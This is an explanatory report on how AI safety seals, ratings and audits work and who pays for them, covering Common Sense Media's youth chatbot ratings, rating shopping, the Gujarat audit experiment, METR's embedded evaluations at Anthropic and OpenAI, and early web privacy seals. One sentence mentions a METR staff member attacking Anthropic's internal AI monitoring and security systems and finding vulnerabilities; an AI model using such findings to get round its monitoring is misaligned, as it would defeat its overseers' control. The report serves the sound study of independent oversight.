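A severe harm that happens with meaningful frequency determines the overall rating, however well the product does on everything else. Suppose a homework app's risk is minimal on seven principles but unacceptable on the eighth, because it sometimes gives suicidal teenagers instructions for harming themselves. If minimal counts as 1 and unacceptable as 5, the average is 1.5, halfway between minimal and low, but the institute would rate the app's overall risk as unacceptable. Unlike a plain pass rate, this method gives severe failures extra weight.

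Assessors rate products using judgement rather than a formula. The grid gives no figures for words such as "infrequent", so two careful assessors could put the same harm in different rows. This makes it hard for outsiders to reproduce a rating, and also for a company to work out the minimum it needs to fix.

The institute currently requires a product to detect at least 95% of clear statements that a user is in crisis. How strict this is depends on how many statements the researchers try. A chatbot that misses one clear statement in ten on average has a 39% chance of passing if they try 20 and allow one miss, but about a 6% chance if they try 100 and allow five. The institute sets its thresholds separately for each test plan and may change them, so two products that passed may have faced different tests.

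Before publication, the institute shows the company its findings and considers factual corrections, but the company can't edit or approve the assessment. If the company changes the product at this stage, the institute notes the change in its report. The method sets no expiry date for ratings and no rule for withdrawing them, so parents should check whether a product has been updated since its assessment.

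### From a test rate to real use

Common Sense Media considers how many people use a product when it sets an overall rating, because a failure rate that might be tolerable in a niche product can harm a very large number of young people in one with millions of users. For example, a chatbot that detects 95% of the users who raise suicide would miss 50 people if a thousand raised it and 50,000 if a million did.

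The figure of 50,000 assumes that the chatbot fails as often in real use as in the test. That is doubtful, because the threshold applies to clear statements, while a real teenager may only say that everybody would be better off without them. Suppose 60% of real disclosures are indirect, and the chatbot misses 30% of those and 5% of the clear ones. It then misses 20% overall, or 200,000 people out of a million, even though it passed the test.

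A chatbot may also do better with ordinary users than it did in testing if the testers chose unusually difficult statements, as OpenAI did for some of its mental health tests. Predicting the real failure rate requires knowing both how often the chatbot misses each kind of statement and how common each kind is among its users.

People also talk to a chatbot more than once. If each of the million raised suicide three times, and the chatbot missed each statement independently with a probability of 5%, it would miss all three statements from only 125 people but at least one from about 143,000. Misses are unlikely to be independent, because someone who raises suicide indirectly once will probably do so again. The chatbot would then miss all three statements from well over 125 people.

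A rating also depends on how the product was tested and scored. A rating based on a teenager's account doesn't apply to a 14-year-old who has registered as an adult. When Emmerson and colleagues counted only a model's worst answer to each test item instead of the average, the scores of their 18 models fell by between 14 and 37 points. Neither the average nor the worst-case score is the rate a real user would experience.

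A parent also can't read a chatbot's detection rate as the chance that a child will come to harm, because the rate measures only one safeguard. Many people whose statements the chatbot misses will get help elsewhere, and some whom it correctly directs to a hotline won't call.

### How people read the labels

Labels sometimes make people trust AI more. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. A certification label increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, more for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones. The interviews suggested that labels could ease worries about data and privacy more readily than worries about how well a system performs.

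*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), an online experiment with seals for AI systems, had a more mixed result. The seals generally made no difference to trust, but people who trusted the organisation behind the seal trusted the system more. If that holds for real products, a familiar name could reassure a parent who doesn't know whether the organisation tested anything. Seal programmes would also have a reason to spend money on becoming well known, which may be easier than making their tests more demanding.

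It is less clear whether people think a label covers more than it does. The closest evidence comes from Emmerson and colleagues, who asked 21 people to explore their dashboard and fill in a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, but only ten said the same of what it did not represent. Answers were also mixed on whether a combined score is enough to call an organisation safe.

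The study used a small convenience sample with no comparison group, and the researchers asked people what they thought they understood without checking whether they were right. But the dashboard lets users open each score and read about the tests behind it, while a logo on a toy box gives a shopper much less information. Many people would therefore probably take "ISO 42001 certified" on a chatbot's website to mean that somebody had tested the chatbot. A direct experiment would show people a certificate for a company's management, ask what the certifier had checked, and compare their answers with those of people who had read a plain description of what the certificate covers.

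### The five schemes compared

| Scheme | Subject | Evidence | Who decides | What counts as passing | Duration | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kidSAFE AI Developer seal | A developer's participation in a programme for makers of children's AI products | Membership, seminars and a complaints procedure | kidSAFE | Payment, with seminars and complaint handling to follow | One year, renewable | No rule in the published steps |
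| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A company's management of AI, within a stated scope | Documents, interviews and records | An outside certification firm | Meeting the standard's requirements, which include no maximum rate of harmful answers | Normally three years, with yearly audits | The certifier can suspend or withdraw it |
| AI Safety Index | A company's safety practices | Public documents, news, benchmark results and a voluntary survey | Seven outside experts | No pass mark; grades from A+ to F | Until the next edition, about six months later | Nothing to withdraw; companies can't opt out |
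| AILuminate grade | One fixed version of a chatbot | Answers to 12,000 secret prompts per language | MLCommons, using AI judges | No single pass mark; five grades, four of them relative to other models | No expiry date; tied to one system and one benchmark version | No published rule for revoking a grade, but providers have had results omitted |
| Common Sense Media risk assessment | A product as young people use it | Conversations by researchers posing as teenagers, company information and some benchmarks | The institute's researchers and expert advisers | Five risk levels; a frequent enough severe harm decides the overall rating | No stated expiry date | No rule in the published method; companies can't veto a rating |

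## Who pays for testing and certification

kidSAFE charges the developers who display its AI Developer seal, and certification firms charge the companies whose management they audit. Common Sense Media runs its Youth AI Safety Institute on donations, some of them from companies whose chatbots it tests. None of this proves that a particular result is wrong. But whoever pays usually has a preference about the result, and often has some way to act on it.

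### What each payer wants

When the company being assessed pays for the assessment, economists call the arrangement "issuer pays", after the companies and banks that issue bonds and pay agencies to rate them. The company wants a good result, quickly and cheaply, and can hire a different assessor next time. The arrangement is common partly because it is easy to organise, since the company that gains from the seal pays for it and has to open its files to the auditor anyway.

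Some evidence suggests that who pays for a rating affects the result. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

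If a pool of companies pays for testing, no single member can easily buy favourable treatment, but all of them benefit from a test that most of them can pass. A nonprofit may depend instead on donors, who usually want to advance a cause. Alarming findings may bring it attention and money, so it could be biased against the companies it rates, or in their favour if the donor is itself an AI company.

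Buyers want accurate results, especially about bad products, but they tend to fund too little testing because anyone can read a published rating without paying for it. Insurers who pay for accidents also want accuracy, which is why fire insurers once set up a laboratory to test electrical devices. But insurers care only about the losses they cover, so an insurer of chatbot companies might test carefully for failures that lead to lawsuits and ignore harms that don't, such as a child losing sleep.

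The state can pay for testing from taxes, so it doesn't need to keep the company as a customer. But it may still want the domestic AI industry to do well, and officials who approved a product may be reluctant to find out that it is dangerous.

### How honest raters can mislead buyers

A company can bias what the public sees without bribing anyone, by asking several raters and publishing the best result. Economists call this rating shopping. In 2009, the economists Skreta and Veldkamp modelled the practice to explain why credit ratings became inflated only in the years before the financial crisis, even though issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. They attributed the inflation to the assets being rated becoming more complex.

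In one model of credit ratings, every agency gives an unbiased forecast of an asset's value. The forecasts nearly agree when the asset is simple, so the issuer gains little by consulting several agencies, but they differ more when it is complex, and the issuer can pick a high one.

The same arithmetic applies to safety scores. Suppose a chatbot's true safety is 70, and two honest raters make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The higher of their two scores will average about 71.1. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the higher score will average about 75.6, and with a third such rater the highest score will average about 78.5.

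AI safety looks more like a complex asset than a simple one, because its ratings vary. Safety tests with the same name often rank models differently, and in 2026 xAI got an F from one index and a C+ from another. A company with two different grades can choose to quote only the better one.

When a seal is pass-or-fail, shopping around for a rater mostly helps unsafe products. In the table below, each rater passes 90% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, the raters' mistakes are independent, and half of all products are safe. Every company publishes any pass and hides its fails.

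| Raters a company can try | Safe products that get a pass | Unsafe products that get a pass | Chance that a product with a pass is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | 84% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 27% | 79% |
| 5 | Nearly 100% | 41% | 71% |

If companies had to publish both results from two raters, a product with two passes would have a 99% chance of being safe. So a second rater helps buyers when every result is public but hurts them when companies can hide a failing result. Both effects are smaller if the raters tend to make the same mistakes, as they might if they used the same benchmark.

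Real raters may also inflate their ratings to win business. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models both this and shopping for ratings. An agency posts its fee, examines the investment and proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors recognise inflated ratings, while "trusting" ones believe them. An agency loses reputation if an investment it rated highly defaults.

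A rating agency inflates a rating when the extra income exceeds the business it expects to lose from a damaged reputation. Suppose a certifier of AI products earns $50,000 for a pass and nothing for a fail, and would lose $1 million in future business if people traced a disaster back to its seal. If an unsafe product has a 3% chance of causing such a disaster, the expected loss is $30,000, and the certifier gains by passing it. At 10%, the expected loss is $100,000, and the certifier does better by failing it. Harm from chatbots is often hard to trace even to the chatbot, let alone to its certifier, so the fear of a lost reputation may be a weak safeguard.

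In the model, agencies inflate ratings more in boom times and for their biggest customers. Competition can also make things worse, because a second agency gives issuers another chance to find a good rating. As evidence, Bolton and colleagues cite research that found lower-quality corporate bond ratings where competition from the agency Fitch had grown. They also quote Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, who acknowledged in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

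Research that models issuer-paid ratings proposes three remedies. In the model, agencies have no reason to inflate ratings if issuers pay in advance, whatever the result. Issuers could still shop around for the best rating, so agencies should also have to disclose every rating they produce. Because an agency that is paid regardless has less reason to do careful work, a regulator should oversee its methods. MLCommons partly adopts the disclosure remedy by naming some of the systems whose providers blocked publication of a grade.

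### The Gujarat experiment

Much better evidence comes from a field experiment on factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state's High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimneys, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

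Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. But plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

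The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 carried on as before. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

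Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. About 56% of the repeated readings met the legal limits, compared with about 84% of the readings the auditors had reported. The gap was widest for chimney dust, where the auditors reported 7% of the plants over the limit and the colleges found 59%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' dust readings were just below the limit, where a false reading probably attracts the least attention.

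The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement can't be due only to more honest firms joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules still put 39% of dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeated measurements.

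About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Most of the difference was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the drop in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have cleaned up most, and they had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. The size of the effect depends on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the drop was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

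The researchers introduced the new rules together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Reported pollution rose sharply when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this rule mattered. The rules probably also depend on one another. Without repeated readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and if plants could still choose their auditors, lenient ones would still win customers. The central pool held money raised for the study, so the experiment also doesn't show how well a pool would work if the companies paid into it.

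Repeating a small share of readings can deter a lot of cheating. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of being repeated, the chance that at least one is repeated is 89%. Repeating tests of a publicly sold chatbot would be fairly cheap, because a second tester could open an account and rerun a random sample of the prompts. It would be much harder for tests inside a company, where no second tester has access.

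Testing AI differs from the Gujarat audits in two other ways. The colleges could measure the same chimney with the same equipment, but two honest testers of a chatbot may disagree about what counts as harm. Truthful reports in Gujarat also had consequences. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their electricity or water cut off at least once as a penalty. An honest report on a chatbot changes little unless buyers or a regulator act on it.

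### The Youth AI Safety Institute's funders

When it launched the institute in May 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) named several philanthropic funders, including the Walton Family Foundation and the investor Paul Tudor Jones, and three "industry-related" funders: Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit connected with ChatGPT's maker) and the social media company Pinterest. Common Sense Media has since added the Hewlett Foundation and the Bezos Family Foundation to the philanthropic list.

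The institute keeps editorial control, and its conflict-of-interest policy bars current employees and affiliates of funders and partner organisations from its board of advisers. The rule is sensible, but the managers who plan the institute's budget might also worry about upsetting funders, since donors can decline to give again even though they can't edit ratings. How much this matters depends on each donor's share of the budget, which the public list of funders doesn't show.

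The advantage of this arrangement over issuer pays is that an AI company can't avoid a bad rating by refusing to pay, because the institute chooses what to test and publishes its findings either way. Mixing industry money with other donations should also make it easier for the institute to cope with losing a funder. The arrangement resembles the central pool in Gujarat, but without the repeated measurements.

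Common Sense Media's record before the launch is encouraging, because it had already published assessments that found risks for teenagers in OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, as well as in Gemini and Meta AI. It is unclear whether the institute has treated its funders' products differently since then. Even a full set of new ratings might not settle the question, because if Claude's rating improved and Gemini's didn't, the reason could be Anthropic's money or a safer version of Claude. It would be more convincing if an outside group with no money from AI companies repeated a random sample of the institute's tests on the same versions of the products.

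### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some safety evidence exists only inside AI companies, and in late 2026 two of them started letting outside evaluators see more of it. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most advanced AI models. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

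Six METR staff have access to Anthropic's internal AI tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), though it can require them to remove certain sensitive information. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Anthropic also supplies their equipment and workspace. Other evaluators that work with Anthropic, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

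OpenAI's terms are similar but give the company one extra power. In November 2026, it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay may be harmless for a long report on company practices, but if the report is about a new model, customers could sign a contract before they read the warning.

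Evaluators also differ in how they are funded. METR raises donations and reported about $71 million in funding commitments in August 2026, so it should depend less on any one company than a small firm that relies on audit fees. The donors' identities would still matter, since people with a stake in an AI company can also donate. If Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation, as clients of consulting firms normally do, that part of the arrangement is closer to the issuer-pays model.

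The redaction terms had their first big test within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

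These terms prevent the kind of shopping in which a company hides a bad result. They don't let readers check the reasoning, so readers have to trust METR, which is still better than trusting Anthropic alone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case where METR's review made a difference. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. Its private report had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's wording was accurate, but only someone who had read the private report could know how close to two the estimate was.

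METR has also published criticism of Anthropic. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In a review of an Anthropic risk report in May, METR (2026) accepted a conclusion about catastrophic risk but doubted some of the evidence for it. After Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR updated its review, published both versions and explained the differences.

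Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit.

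Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the access. The ban on vetoes answers part of the criticism, but not the point about withdrawal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic could remove them after a bad report, though doing so would be embarrassing and would warn the public. The threat of removal may matter most in small decisions, such as how bluntly evaluators word a finding.

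Most of this work concerns very large risks, such as AI that speeds up its own development, so METR's presence at Anthropic is not evidence that Claude is suitable for a 12-year-old.

### Proposals for independent auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for changing these arrangements. It proposes that outside auditors with deep access to confidential information check the safety and security claims of leading AI developers. An audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

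Proposed rules to protect auditors' independence would make them disclose their financial relationships. Anyone moving from an AI company to an auditor, or the reverse, would have to wait through a cooling-off period. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. An audited company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and a finding would lapse automatically once its key assumptions no longer held. Under that last rule, a seal would expire if the developer changed the product significantly, which few existing seals do.

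One paper on AI auditing defines four assurance levels to show how much an audit proves. The first roughly matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second requires more confidential access and less trust in the company's statements, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. A label reading "independently audited" could therefore mean quite different things if it doesn't give the level.

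Somebody would also have to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States, with the power to revoke accreditation. It could do what the engineering colleges did in Gujarat if it repeated some of the tests as well as reading the auditors' paperwork.

The plan is less definite about payment. It calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay, and for companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund separate checks on audit quality. It also recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI systems and settle open questions about insurance for AI risks. Both steps would bring in payers who lose money when an audit is wrong.

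Some of the paper's many contributors work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions, which could all gain from a larger market for audits. People who do this work also know where it goes wrong, so their interest isn't a reason to dismiss the plan, and not every contributor endorses every proposal. But such a group may find it easier to agree on accreditation than on a rule that stops auditors from choosing their clients.

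Random assignment of auditors, the part of the Gujarat reform that most directly stops companies from shopping for a lenient one, would be hard to copy for the most advanced AI models at present. The Gujarat researchers had dozens of audit firms available, but only a handful of organisations can assess these models, and one of them, METR, already works inside two of the leading developers. An independent body could still choose the auditor from a short list and pay it a fixed fee from contributions by all the developers. Many more testers are qualified to assess simpler products, such as homework apps and talking toys, so a seal programme for these products could start assigning testers at random without waiting for a law.

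## Privacy seals on websites

Websites have carried privacy seals since the late 1990s, and the site has usually paid the company that issued the seal. Shoppers were giving their names and card numbers to companies they had never heard of, and the seals were meant to assure them about what happened to that information, which they couldn't see for themselves. Unlike today's AI seals, privacy seals have existed long enough for outsiders to compare how sites with and without them behaved.

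### An alternative to a privacy law

TRUSTe, the first of these programmes, launched in June 1997. Its founders were CommerceNet, an industry consortium, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. BBBOnLine followed in March 1999. It belonged to the Council of Better Business Bureaus, whose local branches handle complaints about American companies.

Regulators, as well as shoppers, were an audience for the seals. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was deciding whether to ask Congress for an online privacy law. Its report *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999) called the seals an encouraging development, and the FTC decided that a general privacy law was not yet appropriate. Companies that wanted to avoid regulation therefore had a reason to support seals, whether or not customers noticed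 them.

To get TRUSTe's seal, a site had to post a privacy policy, answer complaints and accept monitoring. From December 1998 the licence also set standards for matters such as security and users' access to their own data. TRUSTe could plant identifiable records in a site's database to check whether the site honoured removal requests. BBBOnLine also asked for a detailed questionnaire and accepted only members of a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory complaints record.

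Sites paid a yearly fee for a seal, and the fee rose with their revenue. BBBOnLine charged between $150 and $3,000 in 1999. *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (Connolly, 2008) reports that TRUSTe charged between $500 and $25,000 by 2008. A TRUSTe fact sheet (2007) lists $4.4 million in seal revenue and four corporate sponsors. Two of the sponsors, AOL and Microsoft, had also held TRUSTe's seal.

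TRUSTe originally planned three icons to show whether a site's privacy practices were good, acceptable or bad. According to an account quoted by Connolly, it dropped the plan because no site wanted to display the bad icon and the three looked too similar. TRUSTe settled on a single badge instead. Its chief executive later said that TRUSTe would not attract companies if it required every user's consent for any use of personal information.

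Sites with seals had better privacy statements than sites in general, according to the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000). Staff read the statements of 335 busy sites chosen at random. Of the 27 sites with a seal, 52% offered at least some notice, choice, access and security, compared with 20% of all the sites that collected identifying information. But the staff gave credit generously and did not check whether sites did what they said. Only about 8% of the sites had a seal, and the FTC voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a privacy law.

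### Edelman's comparison

Benjamin Edelman, an economist at Harvard Business School, checked how websites behaved. His 2009 paper, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited and tested sites. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware, and it looked for scams and links to other bad sites. Edelman combined these results with the certifiers' membership lists and a list of roughly half a million of the most visited sites.

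| Group of sites | Untrustworthy | Total | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 50 | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 13,148 | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 3 | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 13,196 | 529,094 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A well-informed visitor should therefore have treated the seal as a warning, but only a mild one, because almost 95% of the sites that carried it passed SiteAdvisor's tests.

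One innocent explanation is that TRUSTe's members ran complicated sites, which have more ways to fail an automated test. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The association with TRUSTe's seal weakened but remained statistically significant.

BBBOnLine's better result could be due to chance. A random group of 287 sites would include about seven untrustworthy ones on average, and three or fewer about 7% of the time. Among the more complex sites, Edelman's estimate for this seal was negative, though that could also be chance. His data are consistent with the seal being either a weak sign of trustworthiness or no sign at all.

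The share of TRUSTe's members that were untrustworthy apparently rose over time, as Edelman had expected. None of the 61 members in July 1998 were untrustworthy, but 1.8% were in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. The rise after 2000 is better evidence than the 1998 figure, because Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, and 61 ordinary sites would have included only one or two untrustworthy ones anyway.

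The 2006 figure of 3.4% also makes the headline result less dramatic. It covers 1,554 members, including many that were presumably too obscure for the main comparison. At that rate, members would be about 1.4 times as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without the seal, whose rate was 2.5%. That is still bad for a mark of trust, but well short of double.

### Why untrustworthy sites wanted the seal

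A privacy seal can be worse than useless when less trustworthy sellers seek it more often than trustworthy ones, a form of adverse selection. A site that makes its money from visitors' email addresses may gain a great deal from a seal, while a famous shop gains little because people already trust it.

A certifier can offset this only by rejecting untrustworthy applicants. Suppose untrustworthy sites are three times as likely to apply as trustworthy ones, and the certifier accepts every trustworthy applicant. It must then reject two thirds of the untrustworthy applicants just to make both kinds of site equally likely to be certified. TRUSTe had little financial reason to be so strict because, as Edelman pointed out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, a certifier paid in this way earns nothing when it rejects an applicant.

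TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early version of the study by saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. That shows some effort, but we can't tell from the overall rejection rate whether the rejected sites were the untrustworthy ones.

TRUSTe's rules also allowed much of what visitors feared. One member, Maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts to people who completed a series of partners' offers. A tester who gave it an email address received 485 messages a week. The site may still have followed the seal's rules, because its privacy policy allowed it to share addresses and TRUSTe didn't limit the number of emails.

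TRUSTe also said that FunWebProducts, one of four members Edelman had criticised by name, was on its public list because of a database error and had never carried the seal. Such errors could have inflated his result, but about 28 of the 50 untrustworthy members would have to be listed by mistake for the untrustworthy share to fall to that of sites without the seal.

Its objection to the outside measure is stronger, because SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy, and a shop that quietly sold its customers' purchase histories could pass every test. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed. He defended the measure by arguing that visitors treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct, whatever its rules say. If he is right, the study fairly tests what people thought the seal meant, though it is still a poor test of whether members obeyed its rules.

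Edelman also cites a comparison of 200 sites by Robert LaRose and Nora Rifon, in which the privacy policies of certified sites allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites. This is compatible with the FTC's survey, because a company can describe its practices fully and still collect far more data than its customers would like.

### Complaints outside the rules

TRUSTe relied heavily on complaints to find members who misbehaved, and it often decided that a complaint fell outside its programme. In 1999 people discovered that RealJukebox, a music player made by TRUSTe member RealNetworks, was secretly reporting users' listening habits to the company. Connolly recounts that TRUSTe declined to investigate because the software, not the website, had collected the data. Few people who saw the seal on the company's site would have guessed that it covered only the website.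 Similarly, a certificate for one version of a chatbot might not cover other apps through which the company sold the same model.

By Edelman's count, TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and reported that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe replied that complaints had led it to expel Gratis Internet, which sold data on 7.2 million people. But TRUSTe had cleared Gratis in an earlier investigation. Two of the sites that Edelman named also left the programme. Carolyn Hodge, a TRUSTe employee, wrote under the company's post that they left because he had pointed them out.

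### The ControlScan and TRUSTe cases

The FTC acted against two certifiers for misrepresenting how they checked companies. ControlScan, an Atlanta company, had offered privacy and security seals since about October 2005. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010) alleges that ControlScan often gave its "Privacy Protected" seal to companies because they had posted a privacy policy, without reviewing what they did with data. Companies without a privacy policy could get a substitute seal, "Privacy Reviewed".

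ControlScan gave another substitute seal to sites where a scan had found a possible severe security hole. These sites could display it indefinitely, and ControlScan did not check whether they were fixing the problem. Every seal showed the current date, usually beside the word "verified". According to the complaint, ControlScan scanned some of the sites weekly and often did not check the others again.

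The settlement included a $750,000 judgment against ControlScan, but the FTC (2010) suspended it because the company couldn't pay. Its founder, Richard Stanton, gave up $102,000. ControlScan also had to notify the sites that had displayed its seals and require them to take the seals down.

TRUSTe's published requirements said that it would recertify members every year. The FTC alleged in *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* that TRUSTe skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe, which became a for-profit company in July 2008, kept recertifying members whose privacy policies still described it as a non-profit. Some policies kept that description until the autumn of 2013.

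In November 2014, TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 in a settlement without admitting wrongdoing, and the FTC (2015) made the order final the following March. The order bans further misrepresentations and requires fuller reports on TRUSTe's certification of children's sites. TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, said the missed reviews involved members on multi-year contracts, most of whom the company had checked every other year (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014).

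The payment works out to less than $200 for each missed review, which is a weak deterrent when the lowest yearly fee for a seal in 2008 was $500. Breaking the order would cost more, since the FTC could seek up to $16,000 for each later violation. In both cases the agency relied on what the certifier had said about its own work, so it didn't have to show that any member had misused anyone's data.

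### What visitors made of the seals

Online shoppers in one survey understood that privacy seals had something to do with trust, but most didn't know what a site had to do to get one or what a genuine seal looked like. A seller could therefore expect a cheap seal to work about as well as one with strict requirements. Connolly found a seal sold for $15.99 a year, and a more expensive certifier that promised to send its seals within one business day and finish verifying the site later.

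There is less evidence on whether seals changed what people did. Edelman cites Michael Baye and John Morgan's study of price comparison sites, which found that merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. He also mentions Realty Tracker, a TRUSTe member that reported more registrations after it got the seal, but TRUSTe published that story to recruit other sites.

A company could measure the seal's effect properly by showing it to a random half of its visitors. Edelman reasons that hundreds of companies would not have renewed every year if the seal did nothing for them. That is plausible, though some may have renewed to reassure regulators or business partners. Experiments with seals for AI systems have also had mixed results, so the logos may not have swayed most visitors.

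Even if only a minority of visitors trust an untrustworthy seal, the extra sales can cover the fee a site pays to display it. Edelman adds that people may learn slowly and judge a seal by its early members. TRUSTe's logo appeared on the sites of Microsoft and eBay, and less reputable companies that joined later could benefit from the association.

### Stricter seals stayed small

BBBOnLine's privacy seal stopped accepting applicants in 2007 and ended on 1 July 2008. Edelman reports that people in the industry credited its better record to its detailed evaluation of applicants. These evaluations also caused a backlog, and according to its website, it had issued only 631 certificates. Accountants audited each site with the WebTrust seal every quarter. WebTrust had 19 sites in 1999 and 28 a year later, while TRUSTe grew from more than 500 to more than 1,200. Visitors couldn't tell a strict seal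 from a lax one, so sites had little reason to choose a strict one. Price and publicity probably contributed to the difference too.

TRUSTe survived by becoming an ordinary business. Connolly notes that it took investment in 2008 from Accel, which also owned part of Facebook, a TRUSTe member. TRUSTe is now a subsidiary of TrustArc, according to TrustArc's *Trademarks, Service Marks, and Certification Marks*.

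Many sites still displayed BBBOnLine's privacy seal after the programme closed, and in 2008 eBay Australia was still showing the logo of eTick, an Australian scheme withdrawn six years earlier. TRUSTe partly solved this problem by linking its seals to a page on its own website that listed which certificates a company held and when they expired. A visitor who clicks on such a seal can find out that a membership has lapsed, but not that the certifier skipped a review.

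Edelman suggested making certifiers legally liable for negligence and requiring them to publish the complaints they receive. Liability would give certifiers a reason to reject a paying applicant, but it would also make seals more expensive. TRUSTe was evidently unwilling to accept liability voluntarily, because its terms and conditions prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

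## App store ratings and privacy labels

An app's page in Apple's App Store or the Google Play Store shows a star rating, a privacy label and an age rating. Customers give the star ratings, while the developer fills in the privacy label and answers the questions used to set the age rating. Because the store publishes the label and age rating next to its own download button, a shopper could easily assume that the store has checked them.

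### Star ratings

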